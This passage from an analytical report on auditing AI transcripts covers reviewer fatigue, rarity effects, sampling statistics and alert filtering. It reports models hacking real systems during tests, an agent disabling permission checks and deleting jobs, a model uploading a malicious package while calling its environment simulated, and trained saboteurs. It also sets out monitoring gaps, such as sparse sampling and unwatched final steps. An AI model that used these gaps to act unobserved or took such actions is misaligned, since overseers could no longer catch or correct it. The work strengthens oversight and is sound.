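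However, "no significant drop" does not rule out a small one. The odds ratio for detecting cancer was 0.998 for every five extra cases, which compounds to a fall of about 4 per cent over 100 cases, with a margin of error from an 11 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women reported a 5 per cent fall over the first 100 cases as some evidence for a vigilance decrement. The two studies' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions. False alarms also fell by 19 per cent in Norway, close to the 21 per cent fall in recalls over the same number of cases in England. Both sets of figures fit a reader who needs stronger evidence to recall a woman as the session goes on, and who misses at most a few more cancers as a result.

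The trial therefore undermines the claim that long sessions cause many misses, at least for experts who set their own pace. An observer who looked away could miss Mackworth's brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Pace also mattered in a four-month field study at a European airport, where Buser and colleagues found that baggage screeners' hit rate declined over sessions of up to an hour only when they inspected many images per minute.

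A whole day of reading may still be unsafe. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, in which 2 per cent of reports from the last two hours contained major discrepancies, compared with 1 per cent from earlier in the shift. The trial is also consistent with the low-prevalence effect. Cancer was rare throughout, so its rarity could have caused readers to miss cancers from the first case onwards, and comparing early cases with late ones would not have revealed this.

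Explanations also stay on the screen, so an auditor who controls the pace is probably more like a mammogram reader than a radar operator. An hourly quota would take away that control. Breaks might still be useful, because readers in the English study recalled more women after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers go up to 200 cases without a break, since unnecessary recalls frighten women and use up clinics' time. An auditor looking for a single dangerous transcript might accept the extra false alarms.

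### When rarity widens a category

Rarity can also make people more willing to count an item as a target. In experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), people judged items one at a time. As examples of a category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. When blue dots became rare, for instance, people started to call purple dots blue. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change.

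The low-prevalence effect and concept change seem to contradict each other, but feedback explains much of the difference. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with targets in either 80 or 20 per cent of displays. In one experiment, 106 people learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed more targets when targets were rarer and gave up sooner on empty displays. In the other, 98 people received no feedback. Their misses and search times did not change reliably, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe similar contrasts in other tasks:

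| Task in which targets became rare | With feedback after each answer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting single items along a scale | Stricter criterion | Looser criterion |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | Low-prevalence effect | No low-prevalence effect |
| Spotting road hazards | Low-prevalence effect | No low-prevalence effect |
| Telling cancerous from healthy blood cells | Stricter criterion, for novices and experts | No significant change |
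| Finding a T among Ls | More misses, shorter searches | More false alarms |

A person told "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times learns that targets are rare and comes to expect none. Without feedback, a person may take a long run of their own "no" answers as a sign that they have missed something. Across all the studies Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every answer increased the shift towards strictness by about one standard deviation. The average shift was 1.8, so much of it must remain without feedback.

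Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback in their experiment and still saw misses triple, but they had told people before each set of displays how common the tools would be. People's beliefs about prevalence may therefore matter more than feedback, which is only one way to learn how common targets are. Kunar and colleagues reversed the usual effect in a mammography task by exaggerating how many cancers people had missed.

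The low-prevalence effect should be stronger when reviewers know that real cases are rare, are looking for something clearly defined, and can stop searching whenever they like. Concept change is more likely when a category has vague boundaries and reviewers don't know how often their judgments are right. Auditors of model explanations work under some of the conditions that favor each effect.

### From images to explanations

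Almost all the experiments above used pictures, but rarity also affects how people judge text. Some of Levari and colleagues' participants judged whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject innocuous ones. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the lowest rate. These tasks are closer to an audit than a search for a hidden T is, though an explanation may contain only inconclusive evidence of danger, whereas an email is either an attack or not.

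Auditors also have no fixed target. They may be looking for concealment, recognition of a test or something nobody has thought of yet, and such vague categories leave room for concept change. An auditor who has gone a week without seeing a clear sign that a model recognised a test may start to count phrases that only describe the setting, such as the mention of "dataset access" that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told their grader to ignore. Besides wasting time, this could hide an improvement from the developer. If a new model gave fewer real signs of recognising tests than the old one, auditors might loosen their standard and report just as many.

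Auditors might also miss cases because their target is vague, since nobody can learn what a danger looks like before it has occurred. Studying harmless material may help. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports better detection after training that did not involve the threats. An auditor could likewise learn how explanations of ordinary coding sessions usually read, and look for anything that differs.

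Auditors probably hear more about their false alarms than about their misses. Someone investigates each item an auditor escalates and may report back that it was harmless, but usually nobody looks again at an item the auditor dismissed. No experiment described here tested exactly this arrangement. But if exaggerating people's misses makes them more willing to say "yes", telling them only about their false alarms should make them less willing. Knowing that nearly every transcript is harmless gives auditors a second reason to become too reluctant to escalate. Planted test cases can supply some of the missing feedback about misses.

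Auditors seem more likely to miss clear cases than to escalate too many harmless ones, especially after they have escalated a few items that came to nothing. A newer auditor who has never received feedback on any decision might do the opposite. Nobody has measured either tendency in people reading explanations. Counting escalations would not distinguish the two, because the count also depends on how many real cases there were.

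Changing the question that auditors answer might reduce the misses. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, in which people picked the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect and required no training. A developer could similarly require an auditor with fifty explanations of a transcript to choose the most worrying one before deciding whether the transcript was harmless. The auditor would then have to compare all fifty instead of stopping early. This would take over an hour per transcript at the longer explanation length, so it would be practical only for a short queue.

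## Choosing which transcripts and which moments to examine

If no monitor or person examines a transcript, anything dangerous in it goes unnoticed. A developer that cannot examine everything should choose what to examine based on whether it wants to measure how common a behaviour is or to catch instances of it.

### What a random sample can show

In simple random sampling, every transcript has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find $x$ real cases in $n$ transcripts, $x/n$ estimates the prevalence $\pi$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/n}$. The method works well for common behaviour. If 20 per cent of transcripts contain a given behaviour, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, whether the developer has a hundred thousand transcripts or ten billion.

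With rare behaviour, there is often nothing to count. The chance that $n$ random transcripts contain no real case is $(1-\pi)^n$. After a search that finds nothing, the 95 per cent upper bound on prevalence is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-\pi)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a developer whose reviewers find no cases in 1,000 transcripts can be 95 per cent confident that prevalence is below 0.3 per cent. That could still mean nearly 3,000 cases in a million transcripts.

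The same formula shows that a sample needs about $3/\pi$ transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. For a 1-in-100,000 event, that means 300,000 transcripts. At half an hour each, they would take one person about 75 working years to read.

Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only a share $s_3$, the upper bound rises to $3/(s_3 n)$. With $s_3$ at 70 per cent, 1,000 apparently clean transcripts are compatible with a prevalence of up to 0.43 per cent. The low-prevalence effect makes reviewers miss more cases, because real cases are rarest in a random sample.

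Small random samples can still expose an automatic monitor that fails often. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, says that researchers spent tens of hours manually reading transcripts in settings where Claude models had done the scoring. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that did not depend on the models' scores. They did not find many important cases that the scorers had missed. This is evidence against frequent failures, but it does not rule out rare ones. Someone who reads two transcripts an hour would read forty in twenty hours, and finding no problems in those forty would still be compatible with problems in about 7 per cent of all transcripts.

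### Sampling more where the risk is higher

Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The developer can then examine a larger share of the transcripts in groups where it expects problems.

Suppose that a million transcripts contain 100 real cases, and the developer can examine 10,000 transcripts. Agents with access to sensitive systems produced 20,000 of the transcripts, and these contain 80 of the cases. A simple random sample of 10,000 contains one real case on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. If the developer instead samples 5,000 transcripts at random from these agents and 5,000 from the rest, the sample contains about 20 real cases on average.

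Risk-weighted sampling goes further and gives each transcript its own chance of selection, which might depend on a score from a monitor that takes little compute. Both methods over-represent risky transcripts, so the share of cases in the sample is higher than the true prevalence. Twenty cases in 10,000 is 0.2 per cent, which is twenty times the true figure of 0.01 per cent.

The inverse-probability estimator, also known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, corrects for this. Write $N$ for the number of transcripts and $q_i$ for the chance that the developer selects transcript $i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the transcript is a real case and 0 if it is harmless. The estimate from a sample $S$ is

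$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

A case that had a 1-in-4 chance of selection counts as four cases. The estimate, averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, equals the true prevalence, because each real case enters the sum with probability $q_i$ and adds $1/q_i$ when it does.

In the example, about 20 cases from the sensitive group count as 80. A case from the rest had only a 1-in-196 chance of selection, so it counts as 196, and this large weight makes the estimate unstable. About 90 per cent of the time, the sample contains none of the 20 cases in the larger group, and the estimate comes out near 80 in a million. If one does turn up, the estimate jumps to about 276. If the developer selects transcripts independently, the variance is

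$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\frac{1-q_i}{q_i},$$

which gives a standard error of about 64 cases in a million, compared with about 100 for the simple random sample. The stratified sample therefore contains twenty times as many real cases but measures prevalence only about a third more precisely. Mistakes get multiplied too. If a reader wrongly labels one harmless transcript from the larger group as a real case, the estimate rises by 196.

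Anthropic used this kind of weighting in a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models. Researchers looked for training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They graded samples from families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. On certain tasks that involved operating a computer or website, they estimated that Claude Mythos 5 made such excuses in 0.65 per cent of episodes early in training and 0.14 per cent late in training. Across all the model's training episodes, the figure was about 0.025 per cent. A simple random sample of 10,000 episodes would have contained two or three examples, too few to show where the problem was.

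### How online platforms measure prevalence

Large online platforms have the best-developed version of this practice. Meta and YouTube regularly publish estimates of the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Reviewers label a sample of views, so each post counts in proportion to how often it is seen. Meta samples more heavily where a violation is more likely. For some of the rarest violations, it publishes only an upper limit, such as 5 views in 10,000. By the rule of three, finding no violations in a random sample of 6,000 views would support that limit.

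The platforms draw these samples separately from the queue of posts that users and software have flagged. A platform may remove more posts because violations have increased or because detection has improved, and it can't tell which from the count alone. An AI developer has the same problem if it counts only the cases its monitors flag, and it could likewise set aside a sample chosen without regard to the monitors' scores.

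The developer would also have to decide what to count. Measuring prevalence per transcript would give a one-line chat the same weight as a thirty-hour agent session. Counting actions, or giving more weight to sessions with access to sensitive systems, would be closer to how the platforms measure prevalence by views.

Precise estimates require larger samples as prevalence falls. To estimate a prevalence $\pi$ to within a tenth of its value with 95 per cent confidence, a simple random sample needs about $384/\pi$ items, which is 384,000 at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and 38 million at 1 in 100,000. A developer may therefore only be able to set an upper limit on the prevalence of the behaviour it fears most.

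### The coverage that Anthropic has published

In April 2026, the *Alignment Risk Update* reported the rates at which Anthropic examined its own staff's use of Claude. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and the other also reads the prompt, which for an agent normally includes earlier parts of the session.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
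| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Requests in which an agent takes an action, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. A blog post about the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same rates.

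This is stratified sampling with the effort concentrated on agents. To estimate prevalence from it, Anthropic would have to count each real case found at the 0.2 per cent rate as 500 cases, and each one found at the 0.02 per cent rate as 5,000.

At 0.2 per cent, an incident confined to a single request has a 1-in-500 chance of selection. Longer incidents have a better chance, because later prompts repeat what happened earlier. If Anthropic selects each request independently at rate $r$, and each prompt contains the whole session so far, an action followed by $k$ more requests has a chance of

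$$1-(1-r)^{k+1}$$

of reaching the monitor. At 25 per cent, an action with nine later requests has a 94 per cent chance. At 0.2 per cent, even an action with 99 later requests has only an 18 per cent chance. The last action in a session gets no help from repetition, so an agent that does its damage in the final step is the hardest to catch. The August blog post reports that roughly half of all tokens from agent software reached the prompt-and-output monitor at some point.

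Anthropic also expects that a model which attacked once would probably attack again. If a model attacks independently with probability $p$ at each of $n$ opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is highest when $p = 1/n$, where it is about 37 per cent for large $n$. Anthropic concludes that the model will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. But if the model never attacks, there is no attack to detect. At $p = 1/n$, the chance of no attack is also about 37 per cent and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent, so a model that attacks at all is more likely to do so only once. Repeated attacks also help little when coverage is low. The chance of selecting at least one of two single-request attacks is 44 per cent at the 25 per cent rate, but at 0.2 per cent the chance of selecting at least one of ten is only 2 per cent.

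All of this assumes that a model cannot predict which of its actions a monitor will examine. Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some agent use in ways a model could in principle predict, and that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. It expects these gaps to reduce sensitivity by a fixed amount, because Mythos Preview did not mention them when asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. A model that did know about them could misbehave only where it was not monitored. The developer would then estimate a prevalence of zero, however many transcripts it sampled.

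Weighting also cannot compensate for transcripts that had no chance of selection. The August blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's AI use, and the automatic monitoring did not cover it. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

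Monitoring coverage has since grown. The August report describes the position on 15 July 2026, according to thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of frontier models as agents, and the September assessment says it covers nearly all such use. The August announcement gives no new sampling rates, so "covered" may still mean that the monitors read only a sample. Anthropic also conceded in the announcement that its earlier work had missed evaluations, the tests that developers run on a model, often before release. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

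### A search through 481 million transcripts

The gap in monitoring evaluations soon proved important. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had left it open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

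In a fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic explains in the September assessment that its first search missed this incident because it relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the incident when they scanned them.

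Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and logs from subordinate agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search recovered all four incidents and found no others as serious. Anthropic says all four were already known before this scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the scan had been needed to find them.

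Random sampling would have been an impractical way to find the four incidents. They involved seven runs of a model, because one incident happened in four separate runs of the same test. To have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of the seven transcripts, a random sample would need about 35 per cent of the collection, or 167 million transcripts. Anthropic could narrow the search because it knew what to look for. The same scan would miss a model that secretly sabotaged its work without using the internet.

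The search found all four known incidents, but this is a weak test of it. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a method that catches only 47 per cent of cases would find all four 5 per cent of the time. The sample was also not random, because Anthropic designed the wide search after studying these incidents. Finding no further serious incidents is better evidence than a lack of alerts from a monitor that covered 0.2 per cent of requests, but it depends on how well both stages worked.

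The search was possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. A developer that cannot examine every transcript at the time can store them all and search again once it knows what to look for.

### Fifty random tokens

After choosing a transcript, an auditor who uses a verbalizer has to choose which tokens to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. To measure evaluation awareness (signs that a model has recognised a test), they drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. An automatic grader judged each explanation, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one. Two authors also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

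They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 in seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. In 10 of the 16, the method classed more than 5 per cent of transcripts as aware of being tested, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The model wrote this in more than 5 per cent of transcripts only in the blackmail test. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the method flagged only the two about designing evaluations.

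The 97 per cent agreement is less informative than it looks, because one wrong verdict among fifty is enough to misclassify a transcript. By the rule of three, even perfect agreement on 186 explanations would be compatible with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. If errors were independent, that rate would cause more than half of all harmless transcripts to count as aware. The coding transcripts are better evidence that this didn't happen, because only 4 per cent of them were flagged. If errors were independent, that would correspond to an error rate of about 0.08 per cent per explanation.

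Fifty transcripts are a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 in 50 runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation in which 6 or 8 per cent of transcripts counted as aware is not clearly different from ordinary coding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4 per cent rate as an approximate noise floor and call the one-in-fifty rule arbitrary.

In the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model had expressed it in writing. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them, so fifty random tokens could easily miss it. If a passage of $m$ tokens contains the signal and the response has $L$ tokens, the chance that $k$ random tokens include at least one from the passage is about

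$$1 - \left(1-\frac{m}{L}\right)^{k}.$$

Evenly spaced tokens with a random starting point do better for the same amount of computing and reading, because they cannot bunch together and leave long gaps. The table compares the two for a 10,000-token response.

| Length of the passage containing the signal | Chance that 50 random tokens hit it | Chance that 50 evenly spaced tokens hit it |
|---|---|---|
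| 10 tokens | 5% | 5% |
| 50 tokens | 22% | 25% |
| 100 tokens | 39% | 50% |
| 200 tokens | 64% | 100% |

Neither method is much use for a signal that lasts only a few tokens. Even when the examined moment contains the signal, the explanation may omit it, as happened in the blackmail test.

### Choosing the moment

An auditor can instead examine the tokens where the model is likely to be deciding something. Some of the most informative explanations came from these tokens. With the rigged calculator, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. In the auditing exercise with the invented Oxford study, references to reward-model bias appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A random sample of fifty tokens from a long transcript would probably miss any one of these tokens.

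Anthropic chose moments in this way when it investigated the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The transcript contained nearly 1,900 actions. Researchers picked out the 234 in which the model explicitly described its environment as simulated, because a contradiction there would matter most. For 44 of them (19 per cent), the explanations suggested that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. An auditor would need to compare this rate with how often the verbalizer's explanations suggest a real environment when the model has not mentioned a simulation. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

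The researchers also paused the transcript at many points, asked the model about possible harm, and examined its answers for signs of rationalisation. To guard against confabulation, they ran the verbalizer five times and counted an answer only if at least ten of its tokens showed these signs in at least three runs. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (about 4 per cent) met this standard. The rule removes confabulations that vary between runs, but a verbalizer can also make the same mistake every time. Anthropic points out that an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply describe the answer, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

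Software can choose which tokens to examine when an auditor has no particular moment in mind, as in the secret-word tests by Torrielli and colleagues. A hidden word is easier to find than an unknown danger, so their success may not carry over to an ordinary audit.

Decision points are also easier to identify in hindsight. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, an auditor who read only the explanations at the start of the reply would have missed the earlier references to Russian that led researchers to faulty training data.

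Rates measured at chosen moments also should not be treated as rates for a whole transcript. Anthropic's 19 per cent applies to actions where the model had called its environment simulated, and a random sample of actions might have given a very different figure. An auditor limited to fifty explanations could take thirty from likely decision points and twenty from evenly spaced tokens, and use only the twenty to compare one model with another. Running the verbalizer five times on each token, as Anthropic did, would reduce the number of tokens from fifty to ten.

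## Filtering and ranking before a person looks

A monitor that flags only 1 per cent of what it examines can still produce far more alerts than anyone can read, so developers add a second-stage filter. Reviewers see the monitor's false alarms, but they never see the real cases that the filter discards.

### Thirty summaries a week

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* describes the system the company used in April 2026 to monitor its own staff's use of Claude. Two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, screened the traffic first. The one that read only Claude's output flagged 1.2 per cent of the traffic it examined. The one that also read the prompt flagged 0.3 per cent in an early version, and about 1 per cent once Anthropic let it reason before answering. Automatic monitors generally miss more in very long transcripts than in short ones.

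A second stage then filtered out common kinds of false positive. For the monitor that read both prompt and output, this removed 95 per cent of the flags. Software summarised the rest in layers and sent about 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 full transcripts a week, apparently across both monitors, and escalated some.

The report does not give the volume of traffic. If the monitor examined a million exchanges in a week, it would flag about 10,000, and the filter would dismiss 9,500 of those without human review, leaving 500 for the summaries. Those 500 might come from far fewer transcripts, since one transcript can contain many flagged exchanges. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts that receive no decision, but an organisation could report a rate near zero here by counting each automatic dismissal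 as a decision.

The system surfaced several of the most dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had detected by other means. But it did not surface two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, although the monitor had flagged exchanges from both. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it emphasised high-risk pathways, such as sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Accidental deletion is not one of these pathways, even though it plainly violates what the user wanted.

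The monitor and the filter therefore used different definitions of a real case, and dismissing the deletions was correct by the filter's definition. To find this kind of mismatch, a developer has to send the same known cases through both stages, because testing each stage against its own instructions won't reveal it.

Sabotaged research may go unnoticed, which is a good reason to give it priority over deleted jobs, whose owners will probably notice the loss anyway. But an accidental deletion is also evidence about the model. Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was that it sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and a developer who wants to know how often this happens has to count the accidents too.

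Anthropic also changes its filters regularly without checking how each change affects sensitivity. It tested the second stage only once, with five inserted transcripts, and ran no such test on the output-only monitor's flags. If each of ten changes discarded another 3 per cent of the real cases still getting through, together they would discard 26 per cent of the cases that originally got through.

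In computer security, too, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that exclusions written to suppress false positives accumulate in detection rules and persist. Narrowing a rule removes every later alert of the same kind, not just the one being reviewed. The temptation to do this is understandable, since 49 per cent of alerts at one security centre were benign triggers and 0.01 per cent corresponded to true attacks, according to the paper. An AI developer might likewise exclude a harmless behaviour in one model and forget the exclusion by the time a later model does the same thing for a worse reason.

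### What layered summaries lose

In layered summarisation, a language model typically summarises each transcript, then summarises batches of those summaries, and repeats this until the result is short enough to read. A fact reaches the reader only if it is kept at every layer. If each of three layers had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an important fact, about 27 per cent of important facts would be missing from the final summary.

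Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) saw evidence disappear in this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They ran an automated auditing agent on the three saboteurs and two benign models. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, scored and summarised each transcript, and wrote an overall report on each model.

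The scores and summaries of single transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but the overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. All five models often behaved erratically, and the clear cases were overlooked among many vaguely worrying ones. Averages are especially likely to hide rare evidence. If 21 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, only 0.07 higher than for a model that scores 2 every time.

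Bowman then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. Bowman classified all five correctly by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts, including ones that scored highly for bizarre behaviour. The estimated chance of sabotage was above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

Bowman succeeded mainly by reading the extreme transcripts instead of relying on averages. A program that passed the highest-scoring transcripts up through every layer unaltered might have done as well. The audit was also an easy test for a person, since three of the five models were saboteurs and none had learned to hide it. It was harder than usual for the automated agent. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version of Sonnet 4.5.

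### Ranking by expected harm

*RADAMS* (2021) divides the methods for ranking security alerts into three families: fixed rules, scores that estimate risk, and models that learn from analysts' past work. A common way to score risk is by expected harm:

$$v_i = p_i \times C_i \times u_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that item $i$ is a real case, $C_i$ is the harm if it is, and $u_i$ adjusts for reach or urgency. For a social media post, $u_i$ might depend on how many people will see it in the next hour. For an AI agent, it might be higher while the agent is still running. If some items take much longer to read than others, the developer can divide $v_i$ by the reading time.

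Meta has ranked its moderation queue in roughly this way since 2020, using the likely severity of a violation, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This suits a platform because each extra view can add to the harm, so a late review prevents less of it. But platforms have published little about the posts their reviewers never reach, so the main evidence for the rule is that large organisations use it.

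The rule can keep readers from seeing a rare, severe item. Suppose a developer has two equally urgent kinds of alerts, and its readers have time for 50 alerts a week.

| Kind of alert | Alerts a week | Probability of being real | Harm if real | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless deletion | 300 | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Tampering with a safety monitor | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

Every deletion alert ranks above every tampering alert, so readers never open a tampering alert. Over a year, they would miss about five real alerts among the 5,200 about tampering.

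This ranking is correct if the assumed numbers are, because reading 50 deletion alerts deals with 150 units of expected harm and reading 50 tampering alerts deals with 50. But the order reverses if tampering is more than three times as harmful as assumed, or if more than 0.3 per cent of the tampering alerts are real. A developer is unlikely to know either figure that precisely, especially for tampering, which its readers have never confirmed.

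The formula also gives every deletion the same value, but in an audit the first confirmed deletion shows that the model does this, and the fortieth adds little information. If each deletion alert is worth 10 per cent less than the one before, readers should switch to tampering alerts after reading eleven deletion alerts.

A simpler remedy is to reserve ten of the 50 places in the queue for tampering alerts. This would reduce the expected harm dealt with each week from 150 units to 130, but over a year it would give readers a 41 per cent chance of opening at least one real case and improve the estimate of how often these alerts are real. Reserved places would also help in Anthropic's second stage, which made the opposite choice from the ranking in this example, favouring the severe pathways and losing the deletions.

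### Grouping duplicates

Many alerts share a cause. An attacker who tries a thousand passwords can set off a thousand alerts, and a verbalizer can repeat one claim at fifty neighbouring tokens. Grouping combines each set into a single item to review.

Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* follows two weeks of data from the security company's customers through an entire pipeline:

| Step | Items left | Share of previous step |
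|---|---|---|
| Record events | 11.8 trillion | |
| Flag possible threats | about 2.6 billion | 0.02% |
| Group duplicates and related alerts | 251.4 million | about 10% |
| Suppress known harmless activity | 211 million | 84% |
| Keep only high and critical severity | 138,917 | 0.07% |
| Close alerts that a trained model rates as unlikely threats | 81,573 | 59% |

Grouping removed nine in ten alerts, but the crude severity step set aside more than 99.9 per cent of those that reached it. It used a fixed label from the detector, which Sophos concedes is not always precise. Analysts consulted the lower-severity alerts only as context for the higher-severity ones.

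In the case Sophos describes, two high-scoring alerts about possible password theft led analysts to malware on one customer's machine. The malware alerts had low scores because alerts of that type are often false, and they were convincing only alongside the password-theft alerts. If the attack had produced no high-severity alert, nothing would have prompted an analyst to look at the rest. Sophos does not report how many attacks the pipeline missed.

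Grouping becomes dangerous when one verdict applies to the whole group. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes DeepCase, a security system that clusters similar sequences of alerts. Analysts review ten sequences from a cluster before they label it. If a cluster of 1,000 sequences contained one real attack, a random sample of ten would have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

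Grouping explanations could lose evidence in the same way. In the rigged calculator case, software that kept only the most frequent claims could have dropped the references to deception, which appeared at just one token. If it kept every claim and listed the tokens where each appeared, the reader would see both the references and when they occurred.

The size of a group can help with ranking. *CT0* (2026) describes a test on 1.59 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups by machine, type of alert and five-minute period, with time to review about a quarter of the groups. Ranking by the number of alerts in each group kept 42.4 per cent of the groups linked to attacks. Ranking by a specialised AI model kept 6.0 per cent, while a random choice would have kept about a quarter. The model received little information beyond the type of alert and a rough count. Counting probably did well because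 attacks such as network scans set off many alerts, but it would rank an intruder who set off only one alert near the bottom.

### Learning to defer

Software can also decide, for each item, whether to make the decision itself or pass it to a person. Machine-learning researchers call this learning to defer. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is real, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, as before. If software decides alone, the lowest expected cost is the smaller of $p\,C_M$, from dismissing the item, and $(1-p)\,C_F$, from escalating it. Suppose a person misses a share $m$ of real cases, raises false alarms on a share $f$ of harmless ones, and spends time worth $c$. The item should go to the person if

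$$p\,m\,C_M + (1-p)\,f\,C_F + c \;<\; \min\left[\,p\,C_M,\ (1-p)\,C_F\,\right].$$

Suppose an item has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, and we assign a loss of 1,000 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.2 to a person's time. Software alone has an expected loss of about 1. A person who misses 30 per cent of real cases and wrongly escalates 5 per cent of harmless ones has an expected loss of 0.55, so the software should defer to the person. If the person misses 80 per cent of real cases, the expected loss rises to 1.05 and the software should not defer. A rule based on how well reviewers did in a short test could therefore send fatigued reviewers items that the software should handle alone.

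A simpler approach is to send people the items for which the software's output is least certain. This can work well. Turcotte and colleagues ran DeepCase on simulated attacks and found that it left an average of 8,558 out of 127,152 alerts unscored. Three-quarters of the unscored alerts were malicious. DeepCase caught 93 per cent of the malicious alerts it scored, but only 67 per cent of all malicious alerts. However, items that are hard for the software may also be hard for people, which is why learning to defer takes the person's likely errors into account.

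To estimate those errors, the software needs people's decisions on many kinds of item, along with the right answers. In ordinary use, it gets decisions only on the items it sends for review. For each kind of item, the share of reviewed items that are real may differ from the share among all items of that kind.

Suppose 2 per cent of alerts of a new kind are real. Readers who open the first 20 have a 67 per cent chance of finding no real ones. If the system then closes all later alerts of this kind, it will never get the information needed to correct its mistake. Sending readers a random 1 per cent of closed alerts would solve this with little extra work. Readers would open about 100 of the next 10,000 alerts of this kind, and there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of those 100 was real.

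### Six months of live security alerts

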